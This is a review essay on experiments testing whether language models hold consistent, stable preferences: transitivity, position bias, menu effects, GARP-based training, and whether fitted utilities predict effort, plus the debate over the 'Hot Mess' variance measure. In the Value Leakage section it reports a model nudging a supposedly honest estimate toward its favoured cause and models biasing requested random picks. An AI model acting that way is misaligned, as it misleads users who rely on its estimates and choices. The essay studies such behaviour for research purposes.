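In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about 500 possible outcomes, some personal, such as receiving a kayak, and others global, such as a 10 per cent fall in poverty. The researchers described two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled several answers, and combined them into the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

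They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are a half, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

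Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with random pairs, fitted utilities to the answers, and then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities or had been compared few times. To check the fit, they used the utilities to predict answers they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle also fell as models became larger, to below 1 per cent in the largest, compared with 25 per cent if the choices were random.

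Combining results from both orders of presentation hides position bias. A model that always picks the first option will have chosen each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time, which looks like indifference. Combining the orders is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model values apart from its position bias, but someone who presented each pair only once would see a much less consistent agent.

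The cycle rate also depends on how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Suppose two models have fixed, menu-independent scores that put A above B and B above C by equal steps. The first model has small steps and picks the better of two neighbours 60 per cent of the time. The second has larger steps and does so 90 per cent of the time. By the formula for answer probabilities, they choose A over C 69 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively. If an experimenter asks about each pair once, the first model's choices form a cycle 22 per cent of the time and the second's 2 per cent. A fall in cycles can therefore come from stronger preferences without any improvement in consistency. Asking about each pair many times reduces this problem, because the majority choices of both models would be transitive.

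Some of the 500 outcomes are also very easy to compare. For example, a model can consistently rank an asteroid devastating the Earth against a gift of ten dollars without an elaborate system of values.

Mazeika and colleagues found better evidence of stability when they checked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the request and relabelled the options. The utilities they refitted after each change correlated strongly with the original ones. An easy transitivity test would not by itself explain that agreement. But the correlation could be high even if every preference became twice as strong, and the checks did not test whether adding options to the menu changes the models' choices.

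### Transitive choices and unstable odds

Buchanan and Foster studied menu effects directly by asking 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model answered with a single letter. All 12 were models that answer without reasoning first, several of them nearly two years old.

Every model ranked a portfolio above another that offered a lower return at higher risk. Choices among three portfolios were mostly transitive. Buchanan and Foster took cases in which a model chose A over B and B over C, or made both opposite choices, and measured how often its choice between A and C agreed. Random choice would score 0.5. They give the models' scores as 0.957 to 1.000, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, at 0.857. Since they could only sample that model's answers,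 some of its intransitive choices may have come from chance.

The models did much worse on two other tests. One tested for position bias by offering the same portfolio as both options. A model would score 1 if it chose each letter half the time and 0 if it always chose the same letter. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

In the other test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B. If this changes the odds of choosing A over B by a factor of f, in either direction, the score is 2/(1 + f). Unchanged odds score 1, and odds that triple score 0.5. The models' averages ran from 0.12 to 0.92. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds changed about fifteenfold.

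The table gives the results for the seven open-weight models, ordered by how much their scores respond to return. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Rise in score per percentage point of return | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
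| Ministral 3, 8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2, 9 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3, 8 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3, 14 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4, 31 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and the failures of independence have a common source, because models with severe bias tend to have low independence scores. But Gemma 2 has little bias and a low independence score, while Ministral has severe bias and a high score. How strongly a model responds to return matches its independence score more closely than position bias does, with Gemma 2 the only exception.

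This is partly because the independence score depends on the scale of a model's scores. If they all double, the model still ranks every portfolio as before, but a threefold change in odds becomes a ninefold change, and the independence score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore do well because it barely distinguishes between portfolios, so adding an option changes its odds little.

The researchers' training runs partly support this explanation. They trained three otherwise identical models to respond to return with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and the independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. Multiplying the underlying scores by four would by itself reduce independence from 0.95 to only about 0.80, not 0.50, so a stronger response also made the odds depend more on the menu.

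These failures concern the constant-ratio rule. A model breaks this rule without reversing its preference if it chooses A over B three times in four, then nine times in ten after C is added. Starlings similarly preferred their favourite food more strongly when a third option was present. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences varies, so changing the available options alters the choice mainly when the model was already close to indifferent.

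Position bias follows the same pattern. The researchers showed the seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. The models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. They did it in 14 per cent of comparisons where the better return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent where the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. A bank that used such a model to reject obviously bad investments would not notice the bias, but the order of the list would often determine which investment the model chose from several sensible ones.

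### Whether thinking first helps

Buchanan and Foster found that position bias grew in four small models when they were asked to explain their reasoning before answering, even though this could have let them compare the options before choosing. The advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8, the bias changed from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second.

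The models also responded more strongly to return when they reasoned, but not by enough to offset the larger bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect on its choices as 4.5 extra percentage points of return when it did not reason, and 14 when it did. Measured this way, the bias also grew in the other three models.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the opposite pattern in a broader sample of 20 models. They measured position bias on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76 per cent of the time. When choosing between questions to answer, models that reasoned before answering had an average bias of 94 points, compared with 230 for models that did not. When choosing between work tasks, the averages were 101 and 417 points.

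Both findings may be correct. Most of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested were also more capable, and their developers had trained them to reason, whereas Buchanan and Foster asked small models to explain themselves. A small model may start its explanation with the first option, argue for it, and therefore choose it. Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability by running one capable model with its reasoning switched on and off.

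### Capability and cycles

Omohundro's argument predicts that more capable systems will become more consistent, and Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis predicts the reverse. Wang and colleagues compared the 20 models' cycle rates with their scores on a general capability index. The scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers used two sets of choices. In the first, a model saw two questions at a time, nearly all from the website Quora, and chose which to answer. It compared every pair within 20 groups of ten questions, making 900 choices. In the second, it chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI assembled to test models on real work. It compared every pair within 20 groups of nine tasks, making 720 choices. The model had to start on whatever it chose. The researchers listed each pair in random order and counted cycles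 in the model's raw choices, without correcting for position.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate). When the researchers excluded six models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation among the other 14 was −0.60. The rank correlation among those 14 was weaker, at −0.43, and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.13).

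The trend on the GDPval tasks was less robust. Before any models were removed, the correlation was between −0.41 and −0.63 on six alternative measures of capability, two of which covered only 15 or 16 of the 20 models. After the researchers removed seven models with strong position bias, the correlation with the main index was −0.25 (p = 0.42). Five of those seven were among the eight least capable models, so much of the original trend may have come from weak models that often picked an option for its position. But the remaining 13 models are too few to settle this, since a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.70 to +0.35 for their correlation.

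Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This reasoning is right for predicting how a model will behave when someone shows it each pair once. It is less convincing for judging whether capable models have more stable values, because position bias can create cycles in a model whose values are perfectly stable. A model's position bias can also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points on the Quora questions and the first by 196 on the work tasks.

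Both results are harder to interpret because more capable models also had stronger preferences, with correlations between capability and preference strength of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the work tasks. Stronger preferences reduce cycles when each pair appears only once, as in the made-up example with rates of 22 and 2 per cent, so the published correlations do not show how much of the improvement came from more stable scores. Researchers could find out by simulating each model's choices from its fitted scores, including its position bias. If the real choices contained more cycles than the simulated ones, the model's scores must have changed from one menu to another. Researchers could then check whether the excess is smaller in more capable models.

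So far, the evidence on transitivity modestly supports Omohundro's prediction and does not support Sohl-Dickstein's. On independence, however, the largest open-weight Gemma and Qwen models in Buchanan and Foster's sample scored lower than the smaller ones, though this may again reflect the strength of their responses.

### Assigned roles

A developer can tell a model to answer as almost anyone. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen that found that assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

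How much contradictions in a model's choices matter depends on where they occur. Suppose a model has 8 to spend in each of two budgets. Apples cost 1 and oranges 2 in the first, and the prices are swapped in the second. The model buys 4 oranges from the first budget while playing someone who eats only oranges, and 4 apples from the second while playing someone who eats only apples. Each purchase would have cost only 4 at the other budget's prices, so the combined record violates GARP with an efficiency index of 0.5. Yet each character's choices are consistent, and a user would be annoyed if the model's purchases didn't change with the character.

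Contradictions within a single role would be more troubling, because the instruction would have disrupted the choices it was supposed to guide. Playing a role might cause such contradictions by making the model respond to details of each question that are associated with the character. That would resemble Stanovich's contextual complexity, except that a researcher can add or remove the context by editing one sentence.

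### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using GARP in training as well as in testing. A developer would generate budget problems, record what the model buys, and penalise the model by 1 minus its efficiency index. This requires no human judges or correct answers. He also considers measures of how much money a trader could extract from the model's inconsistent choices. These are positive exactly when the model's choices violate GARP, but they are awkward for training because they can jump after a tiny change in what the model buys.

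The penalty has the same weakness as the test, because a model could bring it to zero by following a fixed rule or by consistently pursuing a terrible goal. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only alongside other training.

In the closest existing experiment, as Andrews describes it, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) took a model built to forecast numerical series and trained it further on artificial data that satisfied GARP. The model became substantially better at predicting what consumers would buy. This suggests that real consumers are consistent enough for GARP to help forecast their purchases. The experiment did not involve a language model's own choices, so it does not suggest that such training would make a chatbot consistent.

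Buchanan and Foster did train a language model's own choices. They gave Llama 3.1 8 a target utility for each portfolio,

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the degree of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, training moved the difference between the scores of the two answers towards a fixed multiple of the difference in V. One version aimed for a β of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and the other for 0.0045. On menus that were not part of the training, the models behaved as if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. By its own standard errors they fall just outside, but the misses are too small to matter to an investor.

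An earlier version of the training concentrated on the utility difference in two-option menus. The trained models recovered the right β and had transitivity scores of at least 0.999, but their independence scores were only 0.59 and 0.36, compared with 0.92 for the untrained model. Their much stronger response to the portfolios may partly explain the lower scores. The models had learned one utility function for pairs but had not learned to apply it when a third option was added.

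The researchers then added penalties for position bias, for cycles, and for odds that shifted when they added a bad third portfolio. The independence scores rose to 0.80 and 0.95. In the more risk-averse model, transitivity fell to 0.96, with cycles in 5 of 120 cases. Developers can train a model to satisfy a particular axiom, but they may have to target each axiom separately, and improving one can make another slightly worse.

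Training a model for something else can also make it more consistent. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. If it bets on those beliefs, it will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not, so it is certain to lose 20p. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasts that came true and found fewer exploitable contradictions of this kind, even though the training did not target them. Reality is consistent, so more accurate forecasts have less room to contradict each other. Preferences may not benefit in the same way, because a choice between two portfolios or two questions has no true answer to match.

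### Stable preferences, textbook answers or easy tests

High consistency scores could mean that language models have stable preferences, that they have learned standard answers to standard questions, or that the tests were easy. Each explanation probably applies to some of the results.

Some of the best scores come from easy tests. Any model that has learned that return is good and risk is bad will rank a portfolio above one with a lower return and higher risk. A harder test would use a model's own fitted utilities to find options that it values almost equally, then ask about every pair many times in both orders. Sampling noise would largely cancel out, and any remaining cycle would be good evidence that the value the model gives an option depends on the alternative. Researchers found a cycle in worms' choices between smells by searching for likely violations, and such a search is much easier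 with language models.

It is harder to rule out that the models are repeating learned answers. Finance textbooks describe portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and recommend much the same attitude to risk that the models displayed. The economists who passed Harbaugh's budget test by always choosing one good knew what the test was for, and a language model's training text may have covered GARP too. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that overlapping training text is the reason. That would fit learned answers, but the models could also have real preferences shaped by the same text, as people who grew up with the same books can.

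A language model that gave the textbook answer in every situation would satisfy a consistency model, because consistency models don't specify where preferences must come from. Removing the textbook wording could help distinguish stable preferences from learned answers, since stable preferences should carry over to a new description of the same choice, while learned answers may not.

To test the effect of wording, Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences in their prompt with a compact list of the same numbers. Estimated risk aversion in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Under the original wording, raising a portfolio's standard deviation from 10 to 20 per cent affected the model's choices about as much as cutting its return by 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 points under the compact wording. The model's choices were almost perfectly transitive under both wordings,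 so a researcher who tested only one could have reported a consistent agent and been badly wrong about what it would choose under the other.

Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion was far steadier, at 0.0045 with the original wording, 0.0044 with the compact wording and 0.0050 with a third. But it had the lowest independence score of the 12 models and always chose by position when the portfolios were identical. These results suggest that its risk aversion is stable and its position bias is strong, both of which a single consistency score would hide.

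All three wordings still came from finance. A stronger test would present the same trade-offs as choices between seeds with uncertain harvests, or routes with uncertain journey times, and use the preferences from one setting to predict choices in another. People's attitudes to risk also differ between settings, so failing this test would not show that language models differ from people. Researchers could calibrate the test with Buchanan and Foster's models, which were trained to have a known level of risk aversion. If a model trained to be cautious with portfolios chose seeds no more cautiously than before, it would have learned only how to answer questions about portfolios. Researchers would then have reason to suspect the same of models that pass the finance version without this training.

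## Whether consistent choices carry over into what an artificial agent does

A language model's stated preferences over hundreds of outcomes might be almost perfectly consistent, yet have no effect on anything else it does. Its utility function would then describe how it answers questions about its preferences, but very little of its other behaviour.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such a gap in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. In three of the four domains, an outcome was a number of lives saved among followers of a religion, members of an animal species or people of a country. In the fourth, it was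 a government policy.

The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.889. Some of this accuracy comes from easy pairs, many of which can be predicted correctly by always choosing the option that saves more lives. Accuracy was still 0.921 for choices between policies, where no such simple rule is available.

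The researchers then asked each model to write a persuasive essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, or a report on what caused a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

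Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw the entries in both orders and could declare a tie. The judges picked a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs. If preferences motivated the models that wrote the entries, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether changing the prompt would affect the quality of the writing. They added a plea for maximum effort, told the model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", or promised that success would fund something harmful.

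| Comparison | Side counted | Share of decided pairs won | Clear improvements among 28 model–task combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | Plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | – |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect of preferences was probably small. The count of zero is less informative, because a model had about 138 decided pairs per task on average and would have needed to win roughly 64 per cent of them to count as a clear improvement.

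The plea succeeded partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman explains that a similar plea did not improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers chose writing tasks on which it did work. This was a sensible way to find tasks where effort could vary, but it favoured tasks where instructions affect performance.

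### Why a ranking might not affect effort

Weak incentives are one possible explanation. A model that maximises expected utility should make an extra effort when

q(u₁ − u₀) > c,

where q is how much the effort raises its chance of winning, u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of winning and losing, and c is the cost of the effort. If effort cost nothing, the model would do its best for any good outcome, however low in its ranking. Saving one person from Norway was near the bottom of several rankings but is still better than saving nobody, so the two entries would be equally good.

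The plea counts against this version of the explanation because it improved the writing even though both prompts in that comparison promised to fund a healthcare project at a children's hospital. The models had therefore not already been doing their best. Larger differences in utility also did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a competition with no promised outcome. If the effort required explains these results, avoiding a little extra care over an essay must have had more utility for the models than improving the chance of saving 1,000 lives.

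But q could also have been close to zero. The prompts did not say how many entries were competing, and a model might have doubted that a sponsor would save lives because of an essay about bicycle lanes. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The harmful outcomes are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model trained to avoid any request that mentions biological weapons could write worse without believing that anyone would fund the weapons.

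The results for policies suggest that some preferences may affect the quality of the writing. When the researchers sorted the pairs by difference in utility, the preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth with the largest differences. Ackerman says this result comes entirely from policies, because the models wrote worse for those they ranked very low, such as a total ban on abortion. A maximiser would do the same, because it would prefer to lose a competition whose prize it considered harmful. One group out of ten is too little evidence to establish the effect, but it is a reason to test a good outcome against a bad one instead of two good outcomes of different sizes.

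Training could also have taught the models to do equally good work whatever prize is offered. A surgeon may care much more about one patient than another and still operate on both with the same care. Developers reward a model for following instructions, which would explain why it responds to a request for more effort but not to a prize. If so, the rankings may be real preferences that training has stopped from affecting the quality of the model's work.

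Researchers could test the idea by training a copy of a model to write better when the prize was an outcome for animals that it preferred. If its ranking of policies then began to predict how well it wrote, the model could use its preferences to regulate effort, and ordinary training would be a likely reason it had not done so before.

### Preferences that do affect answers

The rankings might instead appear only in how a model answers questions about what it prefers. Other experiments count against this explanation, at least in its strongest form.

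Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ranked 72 possible recipients of donations by asking five models which they preferred. In separate sessions, they asked the same models which recipient a user should donate to. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

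However, advice about donations is similar to a statement of preference, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The results were much weaker when the researchers gave the models tasks to perform. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and correct answers would supposedly earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on tasks that involved using tools over many steps.

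A model's preferences can affect its answers even when the user doesn't want them to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots and revised its figure in steps to 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

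In another of their tests, a user asked a model to break a tie by choosing at random between two leisure activities. Several models picked the activity they had ranked higher in a separate session more often than chance would explain, even when they could have used a clock to randomise.

These models could produce the outcome they favoured by changing a number or naming an activity. Zhou and Ackerman's models had to write a better essay, which might still not win, and this may explain some of the difference. But a less direct link does not always prevent an effect. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

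Preferences about the work itself may be different again. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models had to perform the tasks they chose. They picked the shorter version of a tedious job, such as sorting a list alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of their motivation for tasks agree with the tasks they choose. When a reader cited this paper, Ackerman replied that such ratings may partly reflect how well the model expects to do. His experiment avoids this ambiguity by changing the prize but not the task.

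A utility function fitted to a model's stated preferences can therefore predict some of its advice, estimates and supposedly random picks, but it predicts poorly how hard the model will work. The models in the writing competition were consistent within each setting, since an agent that makes the same effort for every prize satisfies the axioms of choice, as does one with a perfect ranking. Their effort and stated preferences conflict only when we treat both as evidence about the same utility function.

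### Dividing errors into bias and variance

A model can also fail at a task because its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error came from such changes. One of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

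error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The variance share is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

A programming task with a single test shows how the measure works. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model's code passes with probability p. Its average score falls short of the target by 1 − p, so

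bias² = (1 − p)²,

variance = p(1 − p),

variance share = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

With one test, the share is the test's pass rate, so it is 0.1 if the code fails nine times in ten. With several tests, the share is an average of their pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the code fails more often.

Hägele and colleagues applied this squared-error measure to software repairs. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they used a related formula based on the probability the model gave each answer. They also asked questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best systems.

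The variance share rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on every kind of task where the researchers could measure it. Longer reasoning often reflects a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had a higher variance share than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

This does not establish that long reasoning causes erratic answers. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has become confused or keeps switching between two answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, the share should have risen.

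Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error due to variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, the variance share fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their variance share rose because their bias fell faster than their variance.

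Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If an answer has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009, averaging nine independent attempts lowers the variance to 0.0001 and its share of the total error from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for estimates and test answers, but an agent usually can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

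### What the variance share can and cannot show

The share of a model's error that comes from variance differs from consistency with GARP. Measuring it requires a correct answer, while testing GARP requires only a record of purchases. A model whose choices always formed the same cycle would violate GARP but have no variance. A model with fixed utilities can still vary its answers at a temperature of 1. If a model reliably pursued a terrible goal, it could satisfy GARP, and all of its error would be bias.

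Critics objected to calling the variance share "incoherence". According to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a very capable model could have a high variance share while making hardly any errors. The first two rows below illustrate this with made-up numbers.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
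| Z | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Variance makes up nine times as large a share of Y's error as of X's, but Y's total error is a hundredth as large, so its variance is also lower. Most people would say that Y behaves more coherently, because it nearly always does what its developers intended.

On the single programming test, a model that goes from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten raises its variance share from 0.5 to 0.9 just by becoming more reliable. A rise in the share as models grow is therefore weak evidence that their behaviour is becoming less orderly. Harder tasks also need not have a higher variance share, since on a single test a lower pass rate means a lower share.

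The critique also disputes the reported effect of size, arguing that in most of the experiments the variance share was no higher in larger models than in smaller ones. It adds that the small models trained to imitate an optimiser were biased because they lacked ability, so their errors are weak evidence about a capable machine that pursues the wrong goal. Another reader noted that the best strategy in some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, is to act at random. A player who followed it perfectly could look highly incoherent if the researchers scored each move separately.

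Two further critiques question the interpretation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested could explain the results just as well. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that the variance share combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The researchers accepted some of this. One of them wrote that they had caused confusion by using the word "coherence", and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a separate reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post, which the team had revised, but defended the measure. He argued that it describes what kind of errors a model makes and was never meant to show how many. He would prefer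 a model whose few remaining errors were mostly variance, because it would be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal across many copies and over time. He also described the relationship with size as complex and that with length as extremely robust.

He is right to distinguish the kind of error from the amount, but the variance share alone cannot provide the reassurance he wants. Y is safer than X because its squared bias is 900 times smaller. Z has the same variance share as Y but the same bias as X, so it would push towards the same wrong result as X, only more erratically. Judging the risk from a machine with the wrong goal therefore requires knowing the size of the bias as well as the share of the error it accounts for.

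The results weaken the expectation that making models larger will by itself make their remaining errors systematic. They are not good evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's broader hypothesis that intelligence makes behaviour less coherent, because a model's successes also count towards coherence, and larger models succeeded more often.

### Consistency over a long task

The importance of bias may also grow with the length of a task. Suppose that Y's errors in the table are errors at a single step, that they add up, and that nothing corrects them. If the random parts are independent, total variance after n steps is 0.0009n. The bias points the same way each time, so the total squared bias is 0.0001n². The variance share is then

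0.0009n/(0.0009n + 0.0001n²) = 9/(9 + n).

If each step adds the same bias and an independent random error, the random share of the total squared error falls from 0.9 after one step to 0.5 after nine and about 0.08 after 100. Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose with length in their experiments, so their models' errors did not accumulate in this simple way. But the calculation shows that even a slight systematic tendency could account for most of the error in a much longer task.

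Experimenters would need to offer an agent the same kinds of trade-off at different points in one task to find out whether its preferences had changed, because neither total error nor the variance share would show this. An agent organising a conference, for example, might have to divide money between speakers and catering early on and again several hundred steps later, at different prices. As with the two settings proposed for rats and people, extra GARP contradictions between its early and late choices would suggest that its preferences had drifted. The test should also measure how serious the contradictions are, because even a fairly reliable agent is likely to make at least one mistake in several hundred decisions.

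Some changes would be reasonable, for example if the agent had learned that half the guests were bringing their own lunch or had almost run out of money. Researchers would have to record what it knew and how much money it had left, just as they control an animal's hunger. They should also record which options it had already rejected, since Thornley's rule for avoiding losses makes choices depend on earlier ones.

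Separating noise from change over time is easier with an artificial agent than with a starling, because researchers can copy the agent. They can save its full record at step 50 and at step 500, then give the same set of budgets to many copies started from each point. Variation among copies from the same point would measure noise, and differences between the two groups would measure the effect of everything that happened between steps 50 and 500. To separate drift from learning, researchers could start a third group at step 50 and give it a short summary of the relevant facts from later in the task. If these copies chose like those from step 500, new information would explain the change.

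*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Its researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers to separate questions, then used those estimates to predict the models' behaviour in multi-round games. The games involved a model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and an effect on the environment. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while the errors for partners and the environment depended on the game and the model.

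The researchers compared predictions with choices only in the final round, where a player no longer has to plan for later decisions, so poor planning cannot explain a mismatch. Because it covers only one round, the comparison tests whether preferences carry over from questions to play, but not whether they stay the same from the first round to the last.
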